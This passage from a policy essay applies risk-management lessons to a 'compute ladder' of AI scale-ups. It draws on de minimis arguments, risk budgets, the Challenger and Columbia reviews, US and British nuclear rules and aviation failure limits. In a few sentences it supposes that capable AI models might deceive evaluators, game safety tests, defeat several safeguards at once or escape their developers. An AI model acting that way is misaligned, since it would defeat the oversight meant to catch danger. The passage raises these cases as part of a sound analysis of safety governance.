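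A compute ladder only partly resembles the self-torturer's device. The self-torturer is certain to feel pain, whereas a world that reaches the top of the ladder safely gets all the benefits and no injury. Probabilities also add up in a way that pains may not, so a council that can measure a 0.07 percent risk has no excuse for treating it as zero.

The puzzle applies best when the council cannot measure such small differences. If evaluators can't tell whether the next model is more dangerous than the present one, every comparison between neighbouring models favours going up, and the danger shows only when they compare distant ones. The self-torturer can make that comparison because he can try a high setting and then turn the dial back, but a council cannot try out 10^30 FLOP and then go back.

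### Risks too small to count

People often ignore tiny risks. A *de minimis* risk is one so small that a decision-maker may legitimately ignore it. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a theory of how people should decide should not include a threshold for such risks.

The size of a risk depends on how someone divides it up. If a person is certain to die in one of a million equally likely ways, each way has a probability of one in a million. An analyst who checks each way separately and ignores any probability below one in 100,000 will therefore ignore a certain death. The analyst could apply the threshold to the total instead, but would first have to find and add up every small risk. Stefánsson and Lundgren argue that people with limited information and reasoning ability cannot do that.

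A threshold can also lead an analyst to overlook a reason to choose one option over another. Two playground paints might have the same effects except in one very unlikely case, in which only one of them harms a child. If the analyst ignores that case because its probability is below the threshold, the paints will seem equally good, although nobody has any reason to pick the one that could harm a child.

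Aven and Seif have defended the de minimis principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in ..." (quoted in Stefánsson and Lundgren's 2022 response, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*). The defence has some force, because no agency can examine every risk. That is a reason to set some risks aside, but it does not show that the ignored risks are harmless in total.

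Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, defends such thresholds but would let people ignore events that are sufficiently abnormal, whatever their probability. Roughly, an event is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. It is very improbable that a particular ticket will win a large lottery, but its winning wouldn't be abnormal, since some ticket has to win. This definition avoids the splitting problem because an event is only as abnormal as the most normal way it could happen, so if every way is abnormal enough to ignore, the whole event is too. But the definition would not help a council much on a compute ladder, because many researchers expect that a capable model might deceive its evaluators, and such a deception would therefore hardly be abnormal in Smith's sense.

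Like a de minimis threshold, a per-step tolerance can be met by splitting a large risk into small enough steps. Suppose that increasing compute from 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP carries a total risk of 10 percent, spread evenly over the doublings, and that the total stays the same however the increase is divided into steps.

| Size of each increase | Number of steps | Risk of each full step | Cumulative risk |
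|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 4 | 2.6% | 10% |
| Fourfold | 7 | 1.6% | 10% |
| Doubling | 14 | 0.79% | 10% |
| 9 percent | 107 | 0.099% | 10% |

If the tolerance is 1 percent, a developer cannot get a tenfold or fourfold increase approved, but can ask for doublings instead. If the council tightens the tolerance to 0.1 percent, the developer can ask for increases of 9 percent. Under these assumptions, any fixed tolerance above zero allows the entire increase if the developer divides it into small enough steps.

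The council can end up approving every small step even if all the danger lies at a single level of compute. If evaluators knew that level, the step across it would carry the whole 10 percent risk, however small the step was, and the council would refuse it. But if they know only that the level is somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30, each small step has a small chance of crossing it, and the council approves them all.

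The council could close this loophole by stating its tolerance per doubling of compute. At 1 percent per doubling, a 9 percent increase in compute could carry a risk of at most about 0.12 percent, and the whole escalation could carry at most 12.5 percent, however the developer divided it into steps. But like any constant tolerance, this one would not limit the total risk if compute kept increasing indefinitely.

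### Is a survived risk spent?

A *risk budget* is a fixed limit on cumulative risk that the parties divide among steps, actors or periods. Suppose the parties agree on a budget of 2 percent, and each step in a long series carries a 0.5 percent risk. After four steps, the council has used up the budget and has to decide whether to refuse the fifth, even though nothing has gone wrong.

Refusal seems arbitrary from a forward-looking point of view. Imagine a second world whose first four steps carried no risk. Both worlds now have the same models, safeguards and prospects, but the budget permits the fifth step only in the second. If the step is a good idea in one world, it's hard to see how it could be a bad idea in the other.

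But the parties agreed to a 2 percent risk for the whole course of action, as they judged it at the start. Suppose the council instead stops counting each risk once it has survived it, and asks at every gate whether the next four steps would stay within 2 percent. It will approve every step. Over twenty steps the total risk is 9.5 percent, even though the council truthfully reports each time that it is within its limit. Anyone who supported the agreement because of the 2 percent figure would have good reason to complain.

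Whether the council should count the risk already survived in earlier steps therefore depends on what the number is for. That risk is irrelevant to whether the fifth step would do more good than harm. But if the number is supposed to limit the total risk that the agreement imposes from the day the parties sign it, the council has to count the earlier risk toward that limit.

The council can keep cumulative risk within 2 percent without knowing in advance how many steps there will be or how dangerous they will become. At each gate, it estimates the step's risk from everything known at the time and adds that to a running total. It refuses any step that would take the total above 2 percent. If its estimates are sound, the cumulative risk as seen from the start equals the average of the final totals over all the ways events might go. None of those totals exceeds 2 percent, so their average can't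 either.

Under this rule, if research makes later steps safer, the council counts less risk for each of them toward the cumulative limit and can approve more. But it must not subtract a step's risk from the total merely because the step went well. Nobody would be left to raise the total after a fatal step, so these corrections would only ever lower it, which would always favour further steps.

A council that keeps to a risk budget will sometimes have to refuse a step that looks worthwhile. One reason to accept this is that the same arguments for an exception will apply at every gate. Each time, the developer will be waiting, the benefits will be close, the record will be clean and a half-percent risk will seem small.

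It is hard to tell a good reason for reconsidering the total from an excuse. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, discusses harms that build up through repeated acts, and one approach he considers is about when it is rational to revise a prior intention. A council could sensibly ask whether something has happened that the planners did not allow for. A proof that a new training method prevents deception would be a reason to reconsider the total, but four safe steps and an impatient developer would not, because the planners expected both.

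Commitments can also be mistaken. The planners may have been too cautious or may have underestimated the danger of a long halt. The parties could let a separate body raise the limit on total risk by a larger majority, provided it published the new cumulative figure, counted from the start. This would allow exceptions but keep them separate from the routine approvals at each gate.

### The Space Shuttle, one launch at a time

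NASA judged a long series of dangerous Space Shuttle flights one by one. The shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Scientific American's *Truckin' Up to Low Earth Orbit, Part 2* recounts that two flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, ended in the loss of the vehicle and its crew, killing 14 astronauts in total. These disasters were far smaller than the catastrophes that climbing a compute ladder could cause, but NASA's decisions had a similar form to the decisions made at each step of the ladder.

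Before each launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, in which project teams passed their evidence up through four tiers of officials. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes the review as formal, adversarial and open to all. The review failed to stop two known problems.

Challenger's problem was in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The designers expected no hot gas to touch the rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one. The Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the official inquiry into Challenger, found that NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol responded to such damage by increasing the amount they considered acceptable. In March 1984, reviewers approved a flight, reasoning that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches and that a ring had held in a test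 with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion. In April 1985, a ring in another type of joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The booster project's manager formally made this a constraint on further launches, then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight.

The evidence was clearer across the whole series than at any one launch. The night before the Challenger accident, managers compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. With the undamaged flights included, damage had occurred on 3 of the 20 flights with O-ring temperatures of 66°F or above and on all 4 at 63°F or below. Challenger took off at 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

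In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that at the managers' figure NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Over the shuttle program's 135 flights, the chance of at least one loss would be about 0.13 percent at the managers' figure and 74 percent at the engineers'.

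NASA later used what it had learned in thirty years of flights to work out how dangerous the early ones had been.

| Estimate | Chance of losing the shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| Managers, before the Challenger accident | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, before the Challenger accident | About 1 in 100 |
| Risk assessment in 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Later estimate for the first flight, in 1981 | 1 in 12 |
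| Later estimate for the 133rd flight, in 2011 | 1 in 90 |
| Actual losses, 2 in 135 flights | About 1 in 68 |

The 1998 and first-flight figures appear in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), and the figure for the 133rd flight appears in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015). *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report with slightly different NASA estimates that put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen. At those odds, NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, as it did before Challenger's last flight. The estimates may be somewhat high, since they imply two or three losses in the first 25 flights and there was one. But the 24 safe flights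 could not have ruled them out, because they exclude only a risk above about 12 percent per flight at 95 percent confidence.

The shuttle didn't get steadily safer with experience, either. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) found no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main sources of risk. Most of the improvement came in jumps after significant events such as the two accidents. Benjamin and colleagues also report that when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam insulation on the external fuel tank, more debris struck the shuttle and the estimated risk of losing a crew rose by about 80 percent.

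Feynman compared the launches to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little reassurance about the next. Unlike a roulette player, NASA did not know the odds, so its safe flights were some evidence that the risk was lower, but the damaged O-rings were evidence that it was higher. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed and there is no safety factor.

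The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the second accident, disagreed with his comparison in its *Report Volume I* (2003). The board said that a roulette player knows the next shot may be fatal, but NASA's staff did not see their decisions that way. "Taken one at a time, each decision seemed correct," it wrote. Foam had struck the shuttle on earlier flights, and engineers examined the incidents separately. Several uneventful launches might follow a bad one, so each warning seemed to fade.

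Vaughan, who worked with that board, calls this process the *normalization of deviance*. People come to treat a departure from the original standard as normal because they have accepted it before without harm. She began her research on Challenger expecting to find misconduct, but found from the records that people had consistently followed NASA's procedures. Reviewers compared new damage with what earlier reviews had accepted, so the standard changed a little at a time. Senior officials relied on the project teams' analysis, and the Flight Readiness Review ended up approving the changed standard.

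A risk budget would not have prevented this by itself. By the managers' estimate, the total risk over all 135 flights would have been only 0.13 percent. But if NASA had used the engineers' estimate, a 10 percent budget would have run out after ten flights, and NASA would have had to decide openly whether to fix the shuttle, accept a larger total risk, or stop flying.

A council overseeing a compute ladder could guard against drift by comparing every new model with both the previous model and the standards in the original agreement. It would also need people who could insist on the comparison. After Challenger, NASA began to record all anomalies and track them over time. But its safety offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw, and seventeen years later reviewers were accepting foam strikes much as their predecessors had accepted damaged O-rings.

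## How do nuclear regulators limit accumulated risk?

NASA approved shuttle launches one at a time, without limiting the total risk of the series. Owners of nuclear plants also ask for approval repeatedly, usually for small changes such as testing a valve less often, and each change may make an accident slightly more likely. US regulators have a written procedure for these requests. It depends on estimates of each plant's chance of an accident, and the record of real accidents gives some reason to doubt those estimates.

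### Estimating the chance of a rare accident

*Probabilistic risk assessment* estimates the chance of a rare accident by breaking it into smaller events that engineers know more about. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, describes it as a way to determine what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Engineers lay out the possible accidents in *event trees*. Each tree starts with a disturbance and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail.

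Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply 0.05 times a year on average, a figure the NRC uses as an example. The remaining numbers are invented. The plant has two emergency diesel generators, and each fails to start one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 100. Batteries then keep the cooling system running for a few hours, and one time in ten the crew fails to restore power before the batteries run out. When that happens, the fuel overheats and damages the reactor core. In one in ten of those cases, the containment building also fails early and lets radioactive material escape before the neighbours can leave.

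| What happens after the plant loses outside power | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 0.05 × 0.99 | 0.0495 |
| Both generators fail, but the crew restores power in time | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.00045 |
| The core is damaged, but the containment holds | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.000045 |
| The core is damaged and the containment fails early | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.000005 |

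The last two rows add up to 0.00005, or one case of core damage in 20,000 years. A real assessment covers thousands of sequences like these. Engineers add up the frequencies of the ones that damage the core to get the plant's *core damage frequency*, the average number of such accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year).

As with redundant AI safeguards, a common cause can make this multiplication underestimate the risk. If whatever cut the outside power, such as a flood, has a 2 percent chance of also disabling both generators, core damage becomes about three times as likely, at 1 in 6,700 a year. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives the example of the Fukushima site, which had 13 backup diesel generators. The 2011 tsunami disabled twelve of them at once, which would happen only about once in 100 billion years if each had an independent one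 in ten chance of failing in a given year.

### From the neighbours' risk to a target for the reactor

The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. One goal is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The NRC's history of the goals, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, quotes the two numerical objectives that go with them. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. Later guidance for advanced reactors translates these limits into annual risks of about 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1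 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

Engineers must model the weather, the spread of radiation and the evacuation, as well as the reactor, to check a plant against these objectives directly. The NRC therefore uses two simpler targets as stand-ins. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A *large early release*, one that could kill people nearby before emergency measures protect them, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

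Neither target is in the 1986 policy. The Commission left out a core-melt figure from an earlier version, then endorsed 1 in 10,000 in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". It also decided that the estimates were too uncertain to use as licensing requirements, so a plant does not automatically lose its licence if its estimated risk exceeds the target.

The release target took longer because the NRC had trouble defining the harm. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large". The staff spent several years trying to define it, but gave up in 1993 after finding that any definition would be far stricter at that frequency than the objectives it was supposed to represent. The later figure for large *early* releases was easier to justify because the staff derived it from the objective on prompt deaths.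 Staff papers raised the subject of contaminated land in 1997 and 2000 and again after Fukushima, but the goals still omit it, so a plant can meet every numerical goal and still carry a risk of contamination that many of its neighbours would care about.

In 1985 the NRC's advisory committee of reactor experts also endorsed the principle that no single issue or accident should account for more than about 10 percent of any numerical objective. For core damage, that would limit each cause to about 1 in 100,000 a year. The loss of outside power in the example above, at 1 in 20,000, would be five times that limit.

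### Regulatory Guide 1.174

Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), covers requests to change a plant's licence terms. The owner estimates how much the change would raise or lower the plant's core damage frequency, and the estimate determines how the NRC treats the request.

| Effect on core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Treatment |
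|---|---|
| Decrease | The change passes this test |
| Increase of less than 1 in a million | The NRC considers it without requiring an estimate of the plant's total |
| Increase of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | The NRC considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Increase of more than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC would not normally consider it |

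A second set of bands for large early releases uses figures ten times lower, and a change should satisfy both sets. The change should also preserve the plant's layers of protection and safety margins, and the owner should monitor the results. The NRC describes the boundaries between the bands as "intentionally blurry" because the estimates are too rough to settle a close case. Its reviewers examine a request more closely as its figures approach a boundary.

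Regulators treat plants with a high starting risk more strictly. If there are signs that a plant's total risk may be considerably higher than 1 in 10,000, the owner should concentrate on reducing it instead of adding to it, even if the increase would be very small. The signs may come from a partial assessment, a known weakness or the plant's history.

The NRC chose to permit only small increases in risk, though it could have let plant owners use up all the safety margin above the legal minimum. It did so partly because the estimates are uncertain and partly because new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. A council overseeing a compute ladder would have more reason for this caution, since its estimates would be less certain and its industry younger.

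The procedure also requires owners to track earlier changes. Ideally, the plant's risk model includes them. For any approved or pending change that the model leaves out, the owner must report the estimated effect on risk, the equipment and procedures involved, any promises made to justify the change, and the results of monitoring since then. According to the NRC, this record helps show that an owner is not using risk assessment merely to "systematically increase risk".

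### Ten very small changes

Suppose an owner asks for ten changes over several years, and each raises the core damage frequency by 0.9 in a million. Every request falls in the lowest band of increases, so the owner never has to estimate the plant's total. A single request for all ten would have added 9 in a million, which falls in the middle band, where the total would have mattered.

If the plant's risk starts at 50 in a million, the ten changes raise it to 59 in a million. That is an 18 percent increase, but still well below the target of 100 in a million (1 in 10,000). If the risk starts at 95 in a million, the sixth change pushes it past the target. Because the sixth request looks exactly like the first, only a reviewer with a record of the previous five would notice.

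However, the record does not automatically stop the sixth change. The NRC sets no fixed limit on the sum of very small increases, and a total slightly above 1 in 10,000 is hardly "considerably higher". A plant that starts at 50 in a million could make 55 such changes before it exceeded the target. In practice, the limit depends on whether reviewers look at the trend and object to it, whereas a risk budget would make the refusal automatic.

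Changes can also interact. In the event tree above, core damage happens 50 times in a million years. If the owner tests the generators less often and the chance that both fail rises by a tenth, core damage rises by 5 per million years. If the owner cuts the crew's training and the chance that they fail to restore power in time rises by a tenth, that also adds 5. Together, the changes add 10.5, because each increases the effect of the other. Each request would fit in the middle band separately, but the combination is just above it.

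The NRC allows plant owners to combine related changes in one request, so that a reduction in risk in one place can offset an increase elsewhere. But it limits these trades. For example, an owner should not accept more risk from fairly common events, such as a ruptured steam-generator tube, in exchange for less risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes. Reviewers also expect owners to introduce a change gradually when its effects are uncertain or it affects equipment across the whole plant. Reducing testing everywhere, for instance, could let the same fault develop in many places at once.

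These figures are all hazard rates, so an increase adds risk every year unless the owner brings the rate back down, for instance by installing another generator. An extra 9 in a million per year raises the chance of core damage over 30 years by about 0.03 percentage points. In the terms used for a compute ladder, the NRC's procedure controls state risk, not step risk.

### The British limits

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation starts from the risk to an individual. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, sets the highest acceptable chance of being killed at 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public and 1 in 1,000 for a worker. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable" for both groups, and inspectors should not spend time seeking further improvements. The upper limit for the public is the same number as the American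 core-damage target, but most people near a damaged reactor would survive, so a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year gives each of them a much smaller risk of death.

Between the two limits, a risk is called tolerable because society may put up with it for the sake of the benefits. The operator must still reduce it until it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). Under a test from a 1949 court case about a coal mine, an operator may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* cites evidence from a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, which suggested a disproportion factor of about two for low risks to the public and about ten for higher ones. At a factor of ten, an operator would have to spend up to £10 million to prevent harm valued at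 £1 million, whether or not it could afford to.

The legal duty applies at every level of risk, including below 1 in a million. Inspectors use the two limits mainly to decide where to direct their attention. An operator well within a numerical limit therefore cannot treat the remaining margin as permission to accumulate more risk. To test a valve less often, for example, an operator would in principle have to show that the present schedule costs grossly more than its safety benefit is worth.

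Inspectors are also wary of short periods of high risk. Suppose that for two weeks a job raises someone's risk of death to a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year. Averaged over the year, the added risk is only about 1 in 26,000, which looks tolerable. The ONR draft tells inspectors not to accept a justification based solely on this averaging or on the short duration. It also warns them about operators who keep extending the period. An AI developer could make the same argument for a dangerous training run that lasts a few weeks.

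ALARP would be harder to apply to AI than to a reactor. In most British cases, operators and inspectors can refer to established good practice instead of working out every cost and benefit. For novel hazards, ONR treats existing good practice as only a starting point and expects a more detailed argument. Developers training a model larger than any before it would have to make much of that argument from scratch.

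### A target for each plant is not a target for the world

The world has about 400 power reactors. If each exactly met the American target of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, core damage would occur 400 × 0.0001 = 0.04 times a year, or once every 25 years on average. The chance of at least one case in any 25-year period would be about 63 percent. Large early releases, at 1 in 100,000, would happen about once every 250 years.

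If the number of reactors doubled, so would the number of accidents, even if every plant still met its target. To limit core damage to one case in 1,000 years worldwide, regulators would have to hold each of 400 reactors to a 1 in 400,000 chance per year and tighten that limit with each new reactor. Neither the American nor the British framework does this. The US industry set itself a goal of 1 in 100,000 per year for new designs, which the Commission praised in 1990 but declined to make a requirement.

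Reactors on the same site can also fail together, as three did at Fukushima. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) therefore includes accidents that involve several reactors at once in its definition of a full assessment. Shared causes of failure don't change the average number of damaged reactors, but they make accidents fewer and larger.

A limit on catastrophic AI risk for each company or country would have the same gap. If five developers each kept their risk just below a 1 percent limit, the world could face a total risk of almost 5 percent, and a sixth developer could add almost 1 percent more without exceeding its own limit.

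### Predicted and observed accidents

Reactors have operated long enough to give a rough check on the estimates. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had accumulated 15,247 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, they should have had about 1.5 cases of core damage. Raju counts eight damaged reactors: one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, two at Saint-Laurent in France, and three at Fukushima. That is about 1 per 1,900 reactor-years.

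*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives a lower count of three to five events, depending on how Fukushima is treated. For each of several counts, the table shows the chance of at least that many accidents in the same 15,247 reactor-years if accidents were independent and the true rate were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

| What counts as an accident | Number | Observed rate | Chance at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 |
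|---|---|---|---|
| Every damaged reactor on Raju's list | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.02% |
| The same list, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.5% |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 2% |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 5,100 | 20% |

Raju prefers to count the three Fukushima reactors separately, since each contributed to the total operating time. That is right for estimating the average rate but wrong for the last column, because one tsunami damaged all three, so they are not independent evidence. Counting Fukushima once, which is fairer, gives six accidents if the list includes the smaller fuel meltdowns in France and East Germany, and three if it doesn't. With six, the world's reactors have very probably been more dangerous than the target, while three could plausibly be bad luck.

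Manufacturers predict much lower core damage frequencies for newer designs. Raju cites about 7 in 10 million for Areva's EPR, 5 in 10 million for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 1 in 10 million for a Russian design. Even at 1 in a million, the chance of three or more independent accidents in 15,247 reactor-years would be less than one in a million, so such figures cannot credibly describe the reactors that produced this record.

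But the manufacturers make these claims about new reactors, and most of the record comes from older ones. The NRC objects that past accidents predict future ones only if all plants are interchangeable. Plants differ in design and operation, and owners have made major improvements in response to both real accidents and possible ones identified through risk assessment. In *Beware of the Assumptions*, a talk he gave as an NRC commissioner, Apostolakis (2014) similarly distinguishes counts of whole-plant accidents from assessments built from component data. Raju replies that the conclusion holds even if safety has improved exponentially over time and varies widely between regions.

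The objection is sound, since an accident at Chernobyl reveals little about the valves in an American plant, but it gives no reason to believe the low figures. To show from experience alone that a design damages its core less than once in a million reactor-years, 400 reactors of that design would have to run for about 7,500 years without such an accident. The claim therefore rests on the assessment, and assessments of similar plants can produce different results. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group critical of the industry's safety record, describes two plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, that share a design and an owner. The original calculations showed an accident to be about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, it was only twice as likely.

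An error of that size matters less for a single change than for a plant's total. If an assessment leaves out earthquakes, its total is too low, but it can still give a reasonable estimate for a change that has nothing to do with earthquakes. The NRC suggests that owners design their changes to avoid the parts of the assessment they are least sure of. It also acknowledges that some contributions to risk, such as the effect of an organisation's performance, can't yet be assessed explicitly. That is a considerable omission, because organisational failures contributed to the loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia.

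### What a compute ladder could borrow

A council could adopt the NRC's practice of starting from a baseline. Before approving any step, it would estimate the state risk from models already in use. If that risk was too high, it would ask developers to reduce it before they trained anything larger.

It could also expand the running total of a risk budget into a ledger that records the assumptions behind each approval, the safeguards that developers promised and what evaluators learned later. The ledger would need two accounts, because step risk accumulates with each step and state risk accumulates over time. Suppose each of fourteen steps carries a one-time risk of 0.05 percent, and the new generation of models it produces adds 0.01 percent a year for as long as those models exist. The steps add up to 0.7 percent. After the last step, the models together carry a risk of 0.14 percent a year,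 and ten more years at that level would add another 1.4 percent. Better safeguards could lower the annual risk, but the total from the steps could only grow.

The estimates in that ledger would be much weaker than a nuclear plant's. Engineers can test a diesel generator thousands of times and look up how others of its type have performed. They also know many of the ways a reactor can fail. Anyone adapting risk assessment to AI would have to draw event trees with branches nobody has observed, for systems that might try to pass their safety tests and might deliberately defeat several safeguards at once.

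The damage from nuclear accidents is also bounded. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima differed greatly in severity, but regulators could investigate each one and change the rules. The world could therefore learn even from a record as bad as one core-damage accident every 25 years. The catastrophes at issue on a compute ladder are irreversible, so a council could not set its limit at the nuclear figure and expect to correct it after the first accident.

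## How do aviation and spaceflight divide a total risk?

Nuclear targets apply to each reactor, so the world's total risk depends on how many reactors operators build. In the 1960s, aviation regulators instead set a risk limit for a whole airliner and divided it among the possible failures on board. Space scientists then aimed, for about two decades, to keep the total risk from a long series of missions to other planets within one small limit, which is closer to the situation in a compute ladder.

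### One in a billion

British regulators worked out the aviation figure while setting standards for Concorde, according to an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airliners. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those to the design of the aircraft's own systems, such as hydraulics and flight controls. Those systems should therefore cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

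To check a design against that limit, engineers would have had to add up every fatal combination of failures on the aircraft, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an airliner has at most 100 *catastrophic failure conditions* and gave each an equal share:

10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The first two factors had some basis in experience, and *AMJ 25.1309*, the European version of the guidance, cites the historical accident record for both. The third factor, the figure of 100, had no such basis, and the training company Sassofia (2024) paraphrases the European guidance as assuming it "arbitrarily".

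"Catastrophic" here means several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, which is a far narrower meaning than the word has for a compute ladder. Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
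| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Besides meeting the numerical limit, designers must ensure, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. They must also deal with hidden failures, such as a backup that has stopped working without anyone noticing. One accepted method limits the chance that such a fault is present to 1 in 1,000. If a second failure would then be fatal, it may happen at most once in a million hours, which keeps the combined risk to one in a billion per hour. A monitor on an AI system could also fail silently, and a council would want to know how long that might go unnoticed.

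A risk of one in a billion per flight hour adds up over the life of a fleet. Suppose 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, for a total of 300 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 26 percent chance of occurring in that time. If the type actually had 100 such conditions, the fleet would have about 30 accidents. Each condition could plausibly pass the FAA's verbal test, which is that nobody expects it to occur during the life of all aircraft of the type, but the 100 conditions together would fail it by a wide margin.

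The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them since the 1970s because aircraft designed with them, and with the rule against single failures, have had an acceptable safety record. That record is a reasonable defence of the whole method, but it is little evidence on whether 100 was the right number to divide by.

Aviation divides its total risk among the parts of a system, whereas a council overseeing a compute ladder has to divide it among steps taken over time. Engineers can list an aircraft's parts before it flies, so if they find 150 catastrophic conditions instead of 100, they can still tighten the limit on each. A council that discovers its ladder has 20 steps instead of 14 may already have used most of its risk budget. The aviation limit is also a hazard rate, so accidents accumulate for as long as aircraft fly.

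The aviation method would fit a single step better than a whole series of steps. A council could divide one step's risk tolerance among the ways the step might go wrong, such as a model escaping its developers or a thief stealing it. The council would then need a reason to think its list was complete.

### Software and the 737 MAX

Failure rates suit hardware because engineers can count how often pumps wear out and wires chafe. They suit software less well because software fails from mistakes in its specification or code, and every copy contains the same mistakes. The FAA acknowledges that engineers may be unable to list all the states a complex system can be in, let alone test them.

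Regulators therefore rely on *development assurance*, a disciplined process for defining what a system must do and checking that the design does it. The worse the possible effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous the process has to be. The industry's software standard, DO-178, has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Meeting level A does not produce a failure probability for the software. Engineers may calculate a failure rate for the sensors, wiring and computers in a flight-control system, but they do not include the probability that the program itself is wrong.

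The number for the whole system is thus incomplete by design. That seems acceptable for aircraft, whose software has fairly precise requirements and a long service record. It is a poor precedent for AI, because almost all the danger from the model itself is of the kind that aviation leaves out of the calculation. AI developers would also struggle to borrow the process, because they train a model instead of writing it line by line and so have no detailed requirements to check each part against.

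The Boeing 737 MAX accidents exposed a different weakness. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, and assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. The rule against single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so MCAS could depend on one sensor at a time. US investigators later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor fault, which set off several other warnings at once and made the problem much harder to diagnose.

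The software had worked as designed, but the classification was wrong. This mattered because the permitted rate for a major failure is 10,000 times the rate for a catastrophic one. A more precise estimate of how often the sensor failed would not have revealed the error.

Analysts still have to make assumptions about pilots, because the FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If a warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable, an analyst may treat the crew's response as successful, which in effect gives it a probability of 1. Under the 2024 guidance, makers should document their assumptions about pilots' response times, as Congress instructed in a law passed after the crashes. They should also consider what happens if the crew does not respond as expected. A safety case for an AI model often depends on a similar assumption, that staff will understand an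 alarm and shut the system down in time.

Between the two crashes, an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

### Rocket launches, one at a time and by the year

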